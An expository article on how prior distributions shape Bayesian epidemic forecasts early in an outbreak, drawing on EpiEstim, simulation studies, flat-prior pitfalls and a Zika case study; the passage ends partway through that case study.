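# Choosing priors in Bayesian epidemic forecasting early in an outbreak

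## What a prior does in an epidemic forecast

An epidemic forecast estimates how many people an outbreak will infect, hospitalize or kill over the coming days or months, and states how uncertain that estimate is. Health authorities use forecasts to plan hospital beds, vaccine trials and restrictions. They want them most in the first weeks, when there are the fewest cases to learn from. A Bayesian forecaster partly makes up for the scarce data with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown features of the disease, chosen before using the outbreak's own data. For a new epidemic, the prior has to come from earlier outbreaks, experts or convention, and any of these can be wrong about the current disease.

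The Bayesian approach is common in the study of infectious disease. Alahmadi, Belet and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing public health policy with data-informed mathematical models of infectious diseases*, date its adoption to work published in 1999 and give several reasons for its spread. One philosophical reason is that an epidemic happens once, so it is hard to treat it as a small sample from a larger population, as classical statistics would. A practical reason is that nobody observes most infections directly, and Bayesian methods can treat the missing ones as further unknowns to estimate.

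### Bayes' rule on one small outbreak

A hypothetical town counted 4 cases of a new infection three days ago, 5 two days ago, 2 yesterday and 3 today. The health office wants to know the reproduction number R, the average number of people one case infects. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Epidemiologists write R0 for the reproduction number in a fully susceptible population and R for its value at a given time.

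Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value of R in the light of the counts. It is proportional to the probability that value had beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing these counts if the value were true:

p(R | data) = p(data | R) × p(R) / p(data)

p(R) is the prior, and p(data | R) is the likelihood, which comes from a model of transmission. Under the model described below, the probability of exactly three cases today is 22% if R is 0.75 and about three in a million if R is 5. The left-hand side is the posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains R with 95% posterior probability. The denominator is the same for every value of R and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

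For each value of R, the model gives a distribution of tomorrow's cases. Averaging these distributions over the posterior gives the forecast, called the posterior predictive distribution. Averaging them over the prior instead gives the prior predictive distribution, which is the range of outbreaks the forecaster in effect expected before seeing any data. Examining this range is a good way to check a prior, because people tend to know more about observable things than about parameters. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of influenza inside the body, where a scientist may have no idea what value a rate in the equations should take but knows that the infection clears within days, not months.

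### Where beliefs about a new disease come from

R is one of five quantities that an early forecast usually needs.

- The reproduction number. Beliefs come from earlier outbreaks of the same or a related pathogen, or from a software default. EpiNow2's *Prior choice and specification guide*, which documents a package for estimating R and forecasting cases, has a default with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For measles, where much is known, its example has mean 15 and standard deviation 2.
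- The generation interval, the time from one person's infection to the infection of someone they infect. Forecasters usually substitute the serial interval, the same gap measured between symptom onsets, since people notice symptoms and rarely notice infection. The user guide to EpiEstim, another package for estimating R, offers two sources: published estimates, or pairs of patients in the current outbreak where tracers know who infected whom. Early on such pairs are few.
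- The reporting rate, the share of infections that appear in the official count. Surveys of antibodies in blood can inform it, and so can deaths. Without such an anchor, EpiNow2 recommends fixing the rate at 1 and reading "infections" as "reported infections".
- Severity, often as the case fatality ratio (CFR), the share of cases that die. Besides antibody surveys, the main early source is close study of the first few hundred patients, which Britain tried in the 2009 influenza pandemic.
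- The share of the population that is susceptible. For a new virus the convention is nearly everyone. For a familiar one, vaccination records and antibody surveys help.

Forecasters often fix some parameters at a single value, which amounts to a prior of zero width that no data can revise. In September 2014, for example, *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* fixed the average incubation period at 5.3 days and the infectious period at 5.61 days, because there were too few data to estimate every parameter at once. Both values came from a 1995 outbreak in Congo.

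Published estimates can also be hard to reuse. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that two standard models, one with an incubation stage and one without, can give the same R0 but different rates of infection and recovery, so a rate taken from one model does not fit the other. They also cite work showing that a figure can come to be accepted as a "medical fact" through repeated citation, even when little evidence supports it.

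### How much a prior commits the forecaster to

An informative prior concentrates probability on a narrow range of values, based on outside knowledge. A weakly informative prior excludes absurd values but allows the full range of plausible ones. A flat prior gives equal density to every value in a range, and people often choose it hoping to be neutral.

A flat prior is seldom uninformative. *Considering Prior Distributions*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the example of a rare disease. If the prior on the share of people who have the disease is flat between 0 and 1, the prior predictive distribution for 100 suspected cases makes every count from 0 to 100 equally likely, which is absurd for a disease known to be rare. Even if none of the 100 has it, the posterior still gives a 50% probability that the share is above 0.7%. Flatness also depends on the scale. A flat prior on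 the reporting rate is far from flat on the number of infections per reported case. It puts half its probability on fewer than two infections per case and a tenth on more than ten.

CDC's *default priors* documents a package from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that estimates R from the final sizes of outbreaks, most of which die out. The package's prior on R has mean 1 and places two thirds of its probability between 1/2 and 2. It pulls estimates towards 1. This overestimates R where R is small, which the developers consider the cautious direction, but it may underestimate R where R is large. The developers also calculate that this prior, combined with one on how unevenly cases infect others, implies a 14% chance that an outbreak never dies out and, among outbreaks that do, a 14% chance of more than 100 cases.

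### The renewal model

To see exactly how a prior and data combine, it helps to have a model simple enough to solve by hand. The renewal model is the usual choice. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, describe it as a way of relating today's cases to those of previous days, useful both for estimating R and for projecting forward. Each past case contributes to today's count according to how long ago it occurred:

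expected cases today = R × L, where L = w₁ × (cases 1 day ago) + w₂ × (cases 2 days ago) + …

The weights w are the distribution of the serial interval and add up to 1. L is the current infectiousness of everyone who fell ill earlier. In a teaching example by Steyn and colleagues, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for serial intervals of one, two and three days. For the invented town, this gives L = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4. The town had 3 new cases, so the estimate of R from the data alone is 3/4 = 0.75.

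The model's other assumption is that the actual count scatters around its mean as a Poisson variable, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The probability of k cases is then (RL)ᵏ e^(−RL) / k!. Seen as a function of R, with everything else constant, this is proportional to

Rᵏ e^(−LR).

Now choose a Gamma distribution as the prior for R, with shape a and rate b. Its mean is a/b, its standard deviation is √a/b, and its density is proportional to

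R^(a−1) e^(−bR).

Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The powers of R add and so do the exponents, which gives

R^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+L)R).

The posterior is again a Gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate b + L, where k is the number of new cases and L is the infectiousness. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior has the same form. If R stays constant over several days, k and L are the sums of their daily values.

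Cori, Ferguson and colleagues built EpiEstim on this result in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (2013). They wanted a tool that people without a strong background in statistics could run, even in a spreadsheet, and the exact formula makes that possible.

### Two priors, the same cases

In their web appendix, Cori and colleagues report using a Gamma prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 (a = 1, b = 0.2), which became the package's default. A mean of 5 is high for most diseases. Nash, Nouvellet and Cori (2022) explain in *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* that the high mean helps the method avoid estimating R below 1 unless the data support it. This makes sparse case counts less likely to suggest wrongly that the epidemic is under control.

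The default prior is widely used. Nash and colleagues reviewed 281 papers that built on the method and found that 242 had used it unmodified, and *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* still uses the default mean and standard deviation. But the default is only a convention, and *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used the same package with a prior of mean 1 and standard deviation 5 for its COVID-19 estimates.

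After an earlier outbreak of what looks like the same disease, a forecaster might choose an informative prior with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.5 (a = 25, b = 10). The table compares this prior with the default, first on the town's 3 cases and then on ten and a hundred times as much data with the same ratio of cases to infectiousness.

| Data | Cases divided by L | Posterior mean of R, EpiEstim default | Posterior mean of R, informative prior |
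|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 cases, L = 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 30 cases, L = 40 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 300 cases, L = 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

After 3 cases, the two forecasters disagree about whether the outbreak is growing. The probability that R exceeds 1 is about 40% under the default prior and more than 99.9% under the informative one. After 30 cases, the probabilities are 6% and 74%, and after 300 both are practically zero.

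The gap widens as the model runs forward. Tomorrow's infectiousness in the town is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 3, so the expected number of new cases is about 2.9 under the default prior and 6 under the informative prior. If R stays at its posterior mean for a week, two forecasters using data from the same fourteen patients reach very different results: the first expects two or three cases a day by the end of the week, and the second expects 46.

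The default prior has the higher mean but leads to the lower estimate because its b is small, which gives it little weight. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the ratio in the data, and the prior's weight is b / (b + L). With L = 4, that weight is 5% for the default prior and 71% for the informative one. In effect, the informative prior adds 25 imaginary cases, arising from an infectiousness of 10, to the 3 real ones, while the default adds only one, arising from an infectiousness of 0.2.

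In their web appendix, Cori and colleagues re-estimated R for the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore with prior means of 1, 5, 10 and 50, and the results differed by less than 5%. In every version, the prior's standard deviation equalled its mean, which gave the prior the weight of a single case, while Baltimore had hundreds of cases a day at the peak. The test shows that the mean of a weak prior hardly matters when cases are plentiful. It does not cover a tight prior in the first week of an outbreak, when cases are few.

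The formula also gives the number of cases needed for a given precision. The posterior's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1/√(a + cases). Under the default prior, reducing this ratio to 0.3 requires 11 cases in the window. In their appendix, Cori and colleagues therefore advise waiting until at least one mean serial interval has passed and the outbreak has produced 12 cases, including the initial one. The EpiEstim manual, *Estimate Time Varying Reproduction Numbers from Epidemic Curves* (2024), describes a warning for windows with too few cases. The rule is sensible for a weak prior but useless for a strong one, because a strong prior can make the interval narrow without any data. Under the informative prior above, the ratio is 0.2 before anyone has fallen ill, so a narrow interval early in an outbreak may come entirely from the prior.

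### The prior fades, and can come back

In the table, the prior acts like a fixed amount of extra data, which real data eventually outweigh. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a more general theorem that, under fairly mild conditions, the likelihood comes to dominate the prior as data accumulate. They add that this doesn't justify neglecting the prior, because a wrong one can dominate the analysis when data are limited, and large amounts of good data are unusual in infectious disease. Researchers can use simulated outbreaks to measure how quickly the prior's influence fades in more realistic models, and a mixture prior, which combines several distributions, can make it fade faster.

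EpiEstim starts every window from the same prior and updates it only with the data in that window, so the prior's influence returns whenever cases become rare, including at the end of an epidemic. If infectiousness in a window has dropped to 0.5 and no new cases appear, the default prior gives a posterior mean reproduction number of 1/0.7, about 1.4, for an outbreak that may already be over. Nash and colleagues identify this overestimation as the drawback of the high default, and note that at low incidence the method typically just returns the prior. One alternative they describe is to use each window's posterior as the prior for the next. More generally, *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* warns that when data are scarce, a method's assumptions can bias its estimates and support spurious predictions.

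### What more data cannot settle

The prior's influence fades as data accumulate only if some parameter values fit the data better than others. When different values fit the data equally well, a problem called non-identifiability, the prior's influence persists.

Suppose a town has reported 100 cases. There could have been 1,000 infections of which 10% were reported, or 200 infections of which 50% were reported. The count determines only the product of infections and reporting rate, so both explanations have the same likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number, and if one was three times as probable as the other before the count, it still is afterwards. Waiting for more cases does not change this, because if the count reaches 10,000, the choice is between 100,000 infections and 20,000, and the odds are still three to one. An independent measurement,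 such as an antibody survey, can change the odds.

If a constant share of infections goes unreported, the estimate of R is largely unaffected, because new cases and the infectiousness L shrink by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. In simulations in the web appendix, with constant reporting rates from 20% to 100%, the average estimate of R stayed about the same, but underreporting widened the intervals. The missing cases do give the prior more weight, since b is now larger relative to L. The ratio also becomes unreliable if the reporting rate changes quickly, for instance because testing expands.

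The renewal model can be used to estimate R from case counts only because the forecaster has already supplied the serial interval. Alahmadi and colleagues use the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, to show what happens without such information. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so even perfect counts reveal only that difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1, which means ten days of infectiousness and an R0 of 3. It fits a transmission rate of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 0.3 just as well, which means about three days of infectiousness and an R0 of 1.7.

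Without an intervention, both pairs of transmission rate and infectious period give the same forecast of next week's cases. If the town introduces a measure that halves transmission, infections keep growing at 0.05 per day under the first pair but shrink at 0.05 per day under the second. The case counts before the measure are identical under both pairs, so the forecast of whether it will work depends on the prior for the infectious period.

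## Simulated outbreaks where the right answer is known

In a simulated outbreak, the researcher chooses the true reproduction number and infectious period, generates noisy case counts from them, and fits a model to the counts alone. The researcher can then check how much error the prior introduced into the estimates, which can't be done directly in a real outbreak because the true values are never known. Simulations can also be used to measure how much data a forecaster needs before the prior stops mattering. The results tend to be optimistic because the fitted model is usually the same one that produced the data, and no real epidemic follows a model that closely.

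### When each quantity becomes known

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, ran such an experiment on the SIR model. With S and I for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, β for the transmission rate and γ for the recovery rate, its equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

R0 is β/γ, and the average infectious period is 1/γ. Early counts are again useful for estimating little beyond the growth rate, which is βS₀ − γ, where S₀ is the share of the population susceptible at the start. Long after the peak, few susceptible people remain and infections decline at a rate close to γ, so late counts help estimate the recovery rate.

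Case and colleagues measure learning by dividing the posterior probability density at a quantity's true value by the prior density there, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over many noisy datasets that the same outbreak could have produced. Zero means the researcher learned nothing from the data, and a negative value means that, on average, the researcher's beliefs moved away from the truth.

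In the main example, β is 1.25 per day, γ is 0.2 per day, and 60% of people start out susceptible (S₀ = 0.6). R0 is therefore 6.25, and infections grow at 0.55 per day and peak around day 9. The priors are flat, with β between 0.3 and 1.5, γ between 0.05 and 0.85, and S₀ between 0.1 and 0.99. After five days of daily counts, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as under the priors. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true height and date of the peak were also over 20 times as probable.

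R0 and the final size of the outbreak were much harder to learn. Case and colleagues found them nearly as hard as β, γ and S₀, and β was the hardest of all. They describe the posterior narrowing in three phases. At first, it narrows to the combinations of β, γ and S₀ that match the observed growth rate. As infections level off, it narrows further to those that give the right peak. The recovery rate, γ, becomes clear only during the decline, and this slowly rules out some of the remaining combinations. After about day 20, the researcher knows more about γ than about R0.

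A forecaster in the growth phase can therefore predict a fair amount about next week, but the estimate of R0, which officials usually ask for, still depends heavily on the prior. This was a favourable case, with little noise and a known rate of testing. When Case and colleagues varied β and S₀, milder outbreaks were generally harder to learn from, even though they took longer to peak. For a quarter of the combinations tested, the expected learning about S₀ by the peak was slightly negative.

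### One dataset, four sets of priors

If the data leave several quantities uncertain, it matters which of them the forecaster has good outside information about. *Efficient Data Augmentation for Fitting Stochastic Epidemic Models to Prevalence Data* (Fintzi, Cui and colleagues, 2016) tested this by fitting a single simulated outbreak four times. The outbreak had a population of 750, an R0 of 1.84 and an average infectious period of seven days. Each week, the simulated health office detected about 20% of the people infectious at that moment.

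The four fits combined either informative or vague priors on the transmission and recovery rates with either an informative or a flat prior on the detection probability, which serves as the reporting rate. The informative priors on the rates put 80% of the probability for R0 between 1.25 and 4.56, while the vague ones put it between 0.0004 and 27,000. The informative prior on detection put 80% of the probability between 17% and 27%, and the flat prior ran from 0 to 100%.

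All four fits gave 95% credible intervals that contained the true values, but the prior on detection affected the widths of the intervals far more than the priors on the rates did. Good information about detection made the estimated number of infectious people much more precise, whichever priors the rates had, while good information about the rates narrowed that estimate only slightly. The weekly counts were enough to correct even a vague prior that allowed an R0 of 27,000, but they were much less useful for distinguishing a large outbreak with poor detection from a smaller one with good detection. These results come from one simulated dataset with an informative prior centred close to the truth, so they show the value of accurate information about detection but not the harm a wrong prior could do.

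In another experiment in the same paper, Fintzi and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong population size. They simulated an outbreak among 1,250 people and fitted it with assumed sizes from 150 to 1,400, each held fixed. Moderate errors did little harm, but severe ones biased the estimates and narrowed the credible intervals. A forecaster who judged the fits by their precision would therefore have picked one of the worst. With the population set at 150, for example, nearly all the posterior probability fell on a thin band of epidemic paths.

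### A susceptible share that the data cannot reveal

Corbella, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had the same difficulty with susceptibility in *Exploiting routinely collected severe case data to monitor and predict influenza outbreaks*. To forecast influenza in England from weekly intensive care admissions, they tested a model on simulated admissions and then fitted it to three seasons, from 2012/13 to 2014/15. When some people are already immune, an outbreak's growth depends on the effective reproduction number, which is R0 multiplied by the susceptible share of the population. A very contagious strain in a largely immune population produces the same curve as a less contagious strain in a susceptible one.

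The first fits used flat priors. For 2012/13, they gave a precise estimate of the effective reproduction number, 1.15, with a 95% credible interval from 1.09 to 1.21. But a whole season of admissions added almost no information about the susceptible share, whose posterior was almost identical to its prior, with an interval from 30% to 97%. Even the lower end of that interval comes from an assumption. The model capped the transmission rate at 1.12 per day and fixed the infectious period at about 3.5 days, so R0 could not exceed 3.9, and an effective value of 1.15 then requires at least 30% of people to be susceptible.

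Corbella and colleagues replaced two of the flat priors with ones based on outside data. They used a 2010/11 antibody survey to centre the prior for the susceptible share on 40%, and earlier studies of severity to set the prior for the probability that an infection leads to intensive care. The new priors didn't improve the fit to past data, but they did improve the forecasts, which had been too wide to use. The median forecast now stayed close to the later admissions in two of the three seasons, although the intervals narrowed to reasonable bounds only towards the end of February. In 2013/14, the season with the smoothest data, the model overestimated the outbreak until the thirteenth week of the year.

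The antibody survey came from a season with one dominant strain, and different strains dominated in some of the later seasons. Corbella and colleagues acknowledge that the prior was therefore unlikely to be right for all three seasons. They also simulated hospital admissions in a pandemic, which are more numerous than intensive care admissions, but predictions were still good only with informative priors. They conclude that health authorities need to collect data on immunity separately, above all in a pandemic.

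### Bayesian forecasts against forecasts without a prior

Those experiments mostly evaluated estimates. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scored forecasts and compared the Bayesian ones with those from a frequentist method, which uses no prior. Frequentist methods treat the parameters as fixed unknowns. The one used here finds the values that minimize the squared differences between model and data, then simulates new datasets from the fitted model and refits the model to each one to obtain prediction intervals.

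Karami and colleagues simulated two outbreaks in a population of 100,000, using a model with an added incubation stage (SEIR, where E stands for exposed). People incubated the infection for one day on average and were infectious for four, and half of the infections were reported. R0 was 2 in one outbreak and 1.5 in the other. The team gave the methods data from the first 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 days of the faster outbreak, or the first 90 to 130 days of the slower one, and used them to forecast the next 10 and 30 days. They then did the same with real outbreaks of influenza in San Francisco and in Cumberland, Maryland, in 1918, plague in Bombay in 1896–97, and COVID-19 in Switzerland.

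Karami and colleagues used four scores. Two average the error in the central forecast, and one of these penalizes large misses more heavily. The weighted interval score rewards narrow prediction intervals and penalizes those that miss. Coverage is the share of later counts that fall inside the 95% prediction interval. They made two Bayesian fits to each dataset, one with flat priors and one with bell-shaped normal priors. The totals below come from counting the winners they list for each dataset, phase and forecast horizon.

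| Phase of the outbreak | Bayesian best | Frequentist best | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shortly before the peak | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Around the peak | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After the peak | 4 | 4 | 0 |

According to the abstract, Bayesian methods, particularly those with flat priors, are more accurate early in an epidemic. The table supports this for the period just before the peak, but shows a tie in the earliest phase. The counts are also rough, since the published scores for Cumberland are identical at both horizons.

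The clearest Bayesian advantage was in estimating uncertainty. With 50 days of data from the faster simulated outbreak, the frequentist method had a smaller average error over the next ten days, 27 cases a day against 69 for the flat prior. However, its intervals contained only 60% of the later counts, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them. With 70 days of data, the frequentist method's average error was 197 cases a day, against 7 for the flat prior, and the frequentist intervals contained none of the later counts.

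The Bayesian versions also failed in some cases. At day 100 of the slower outbreak, close to its peak, their intervals contained only 13% of the next 30 days' counts, compared with 93% for the frequentist method. In the Swiss data, the first 22 of the 30 days available at the start had no cases, and both Bayesian versions estimated a reporting rate of about zero, so they forecast almost no cases just before the epidemic took off.

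The simulations are a limited test of informative priors, because the normal priors on the rates, though centred on the true values, had a variance of 100, which made them nearly as vague as the flat ones. The historical data give a better test. In forecasts for San Francisco from a week before the peak, replacing flat priors with moderately informative ones cut the average error over the next 30 days from 8,127 cases a day to 706. With either set of priors, the 95% intervals contained none of the later counts.

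### What a flat prior implies

For the simulated outbreaks, Karami and colleagues gave both the transmission rate and the recovery rate a flat prior from 0 to 25 per day. Their frequentist method searched the same range, which made the comparison fair. The prior implies some odd beliefs about the disease, even though it looks wide and impartial.

The infectious period is one divided by the recovery rate. Half of the prior probability is on recovery rates above 12.5 per day, which correspond to infectious periods under two hours. Only 4% is on rates below 1 per day, which correspond to periods longer than a day. The simulated disease has an infectious period of four days, and the prior gives a probability of only 1% to periods of four days or longer.

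R0 is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. Since both rates have the same flat prior, either is equally likely to be the larger, so there is a 50% chance that R0 is below 1 and no large outbreak can start. The probability that R0 exceeds 2 is 25%. If the recovery rate is plotted along the bottom of a square and the transmission rate up the side, R0 exceeds 2 in the triangle above the line where the transmission rate is twice the recovery rate, which fills a quarter of the square. An infectious period of over a day combined with an R0 between 1 and 5, which would describe many familiar infections, has a prior probability of about 0.3%.

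Changing the range of a flat prior changes the beliefs it represents. *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling* (Okolie, 2026), a beginner's guide, also uses flat priors, from 0.05 to 1 for transmission and from 0.01 to 0.5 for recovery.

| Implied by the prior | Karami and colleagues | Okolie |
|---|---|---|
| Median infectious period | 1.9 hours | 3.9 days |
| Infectious period over one day | 4% | 100% |
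| R0 above 1 | 50% | 78% |
| R0 above 2 | 25% | 52% |

Whether this matters depends on the data. Okolie simulated 60 days of an outbreak with an R0 of 3, including its peak and decline, and recovered the true rates almost exactly. In the slower outbreak simulated by Karami and colleagues, the flat prior still dominated the estimates after 90 days. The median estimate of the recovery rate was 13.67 per day instead of 0.25, which implies under two hours of infectiousness instead of four days. The estimated incubation period was four days instead of one, so the fit had in effect swapped the long and short stages of the disease. Cases grow by nearly a tenth per day in both versions, so the case counts provided little evidence to distinguish them, and most of the range allowed by the prior was closer to the wrong one.

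The flat prior still forecast the next ten days well. Its average error of 5 cases a day was the lowest of the three methods, and its intervals contained every count. But the fitted model would be misleading about control measures. Suppose the health office isolates each patient one day after they become infectious. The true infectious period averages four days, so this would prevent 78% of transmission and lower R0 from 1.5 to 0.33, ending the outbreak. In the fitted model, nearly every patient has recovered by then, so isolation would have almost no effect.

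After 130 days of data, the estimate had fallen to 1.36, but its interval of 1.10 to 1.66 still excluded the true value. A flat prior alone is unlikely to produce an interval that is both narrow and wrong, so some of this error probably comes from the fitting procedure.

### The argument over flat priors

There are reasonable grounds for using flat priors. The assumption is transparent, since anyone can read a range and object to it, whereas finding the source of an informative prior may mean tracing it through several citations. A flat prior also avoids carrying over errors from other diseases if the new pathogen differs from its relatives. Okolie calls flat priors "a reasonable starting point", while noting that informative ones can be very valuable when external data exist. Case and colleagues describe their flat priors as modest assumptions about an emerging pathogen, under which just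 over half of the possible scenarios lead to an outbreak.

Flat priors carry information too, through the choice of parameter and the limits of the range, and this information is often worse than what the forecaster already knows. For example, a flat prior from 0 to 25 per day on the recovery rate implies that the average infectious period is probably less than two hours, which nobody believes of an infection like influenza. Such priors also make a forecast less transparent, because a reader who sees "0 to 25 per day" is unlikely to work out what it implies for R0. Statisticians have known of the problem since at least 2008, when *Bayesian estimation of the basic reproduction number in stochastic epidemic models* examined what commonly used priors on the basic parameters imply for R0.

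One remedy is to put the prior directly on quantities that people know something about. Krikella, Heffernan and Jankowski (2026) do this with a mildly informative joint prior on R0 and the serial interval, which they estimate together from case counts. Another is to limit a flat prior to a sensible range, as Okolie does. Both remove the two-hour infections without relying heavily on any one past epidemic. They are better defaults than a flat prior over a very wide range, and they protect almost as well against mistakes carried over from earlier outbreaks.

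The argument for stronger priors depends on how good the outside information is. In a sensitivity test, *Compartmental Disease Models with Time-Varying Transmission Rates* (2023) set the recovery rate to wrong values and found that both the height and the timing of the estimated peak in transmission shifted. The paper concludes that this rate needs strong prior information, but the same test shows that confidence in a wrong value can distort the estimates. Priors from past epidemics have improved some forecasts, as with Zika in the French West Indies, and made others worse.

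Reports that the choice of prior made little difference also need a close look. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) compared two priors on the initial susceptibility of each age group and found only slight differences, at the start of the series. Both priors were centred near 0.09, so they differed in shape but very little in location. The differences also matter more early in an outbreak, when a forecaster has only the start of the series to work with.

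### Contact tracing as a prior

The best information for a prior may come from the outbreak itself. Moser, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Prior Information on Estimates of Disease Transmissibility*, used the renewal model to estimate R0 and the serial interval together from daily counts. They based their prior for the serial interval on traced pairs of patients. Each pair adds one observation of the interval, so the pairs work much like the imaginary cases in the Gamma-Poisson update. Without tracing, they used a flat prior, with one imaginary pair for each possible length up to a chosen maximum.

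Moser and colleagues simulated influenza-like outbreaks of 50, 200 and 500 cases, with a true mean serial interval of 2.74 days. Correct tracing data gave good estimates at every size. They then tried 20 traced pairs with the wrong serial interval distribution, including a set with a mean of four days. This biased the estimates in the outbreaks of 50 and 200 cases, where 20 pairs amounted to 40% and 10% of the case count. They therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the prior should carry no more weight than 4% of the outbreak's cases, or 1–2% if only a few generations of infection have passed. The rule comes from one serial interval and a handful of scenarios, so the percentages are rough. They also advise running the analysis with and without the tracing data.

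They did so for the early phases of SARS in 2003 and of the influenza pandemic in South Africa in 2009.

| Outbreak | Cases | Traced pairs as a share of cases | R0, flat prior | R0, traced prior | Mean serial interval in days, flat prior | Mean serial interval in days, traced prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore | 57 | 314% | 4.43 | 3.86 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| SARS, Hong Kong | 659 | 27% | 2.78 | 2.02 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
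| Influenza, South Africa | 2,423 | 0.8–1.5% | 1.38–1.46 | 1.36–1.43 | 2.2–2.7 | 2.0–2.4 |

The SARS results changed a lot. The same 179 traced pairs from Singapore served as the prior for both cities, and in Singapore they outnumbered the cases three to one, so the estimated serial interval was almost exactly the traced average of 8.4 days. That average may have been too short for the period studied. Moser and colleagues point out that serial intervals were longer, about ten days, before the global alert of 12 March, and most of the Singapore cases in the analysis date from before then. Even a prior taken from the same disease in the same city can describe a different phase of the outbreak. The flat prior was not neutral either. It allowed intervals of up to 20 days, which amounts to adding 20 imaginary pairs, a third as many as Singapore's real cases.

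In South Africa, tracing data made little difference, whether they came from confirmed cases, probable cases or Australia. When Moser and colleagues raised the weight of the tracing data to 27% of the outbreak, as in Hong Kong, the posterior mean of the serial interval became almost identical to the prior mean. The maximum serial interval allowed by the flat prior had a larger effect on R0. Raising it from 5 to 20 days increased the R0 estimate from 1.38 to 2.19 and the mean serial interval from 2.2 to 7.7 days. Even with more than 2,400 cases, a standard score for comparing models only narrowly favoured a maximum of six or seven days.

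## Zika in the French West Indies, 2015 to 2017: priors from past epidemics that helped

Zika, a virus that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry from person to person, began to spread in Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Martin around the end of 2015. Most infections are mild, but the virus can harm an unborn child's brain and sometimes leads to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that may require intensive care. The islands had no earlier Zika epidemic to learn from, but they had records of chikungunya, a virus carried by the same mosquitoes that had spread through all three between 2013 and 2015. Riou, Poletto and Boëlle (2018), in *Improving early epidemiological assessment of emerging Aedes-transmitted epidemics using historical data*, tested whether those records could have improved the Zika forecasts. They fitted one model to the Zika counts week by week under three priors and compared each forecast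 with what happened next.

### Why chikungunya could inform a Zika forecast

The same mosquito species, *Aedes aegypti*, spread both viruses within about two years, through populations with no immunity to either, and the same network of general practitioners reported the cases. Housing, water storage and mosquito numbers differ from island to island, but on any one island they affect both diseases.

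Riou, Poletto and Boëlle (2017), in *A comparative analysis of Chikungunya and Zika transmission*, measured the similarity by jointly fitting 18 outbreaks, which covered both diseases in the three Caribbean islands and in six island groups of French Polynesia. Zika was 1.04 times as transmissible as chikungunya in the same place (95% credible interval 0.97 to 1.13). The reporting rate was about 19% for Zika and 40% for chikungunya, probably because far more Zika infections cause no symptoms. A forecaster could therefore use chikungunya's R0 for Zika almost unchanged but had to halve the reporting rate.

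### How past epidemics become a prior

The forecasting model is a renewal model in which the epidemic can run out of people to infect:

expected cases this week = R0 × (S/N) × (weighted sum of cases in the previous five weeks)

S = N − (reported cases so far) / ρ

N is the island's population, S is the number of people still susceptible, and ρ is the reporting rate. The weights come from the serial interval. Riou and colleagues fixed this interval using published data on people and mosquitoes, with a mean of 2.5 weeks for Zika. The main remaining unknowns are R0 and ρ, along with a parameter for how widely the counts scatter.

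The priors for R0 and the reporting rate ρ came from a hierarchical model, which treats several outbreaks as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution from them. For chikungunya, each island's R0 came from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model treated the reporting rates similarly, but on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0 and 100%. Fitting the model to the three Caribbean chikungunya epidemics together gave a posterior for each island's R0 and one for μ and σ.

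A second hierarchical model, fitted to French Polynesia, where both diseases had already struck, gave the ratios of Zika to chikungunya for R0 and for reporting. The prior for a Caribbean island with no history of its own then comes from repeating four steps many times:

1. Draw a value of μ and a value of σ from their posterior.
2. Draw an R0 for a new island from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
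3. Draw a Zika-to-chikungunya ratio from the Polynesian posterior.
4. Multiply the two and keep the result as one possible R0 for Zika.

The collection of results is the prior. Its width has three sources: the real variation between islands (σ), the uncertainty about μ and σ, and the uncertainty about the ratio. A simplified calculation shows how the first two combine. Suppose each past R0 were known exactly, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of n past values. With vague priors on μ and σ, the 95% range for a new island is

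m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is 4.30 for three outbreaks, 2.31 for nine, and close to 1.96 for a large number. The examples below are invented.

| Past outbreaks | Mean R0 | Standard deviation | 95% range for a new island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1.3, 1.4, 1.5) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| 3 (1.2, 1.4, 1.6) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

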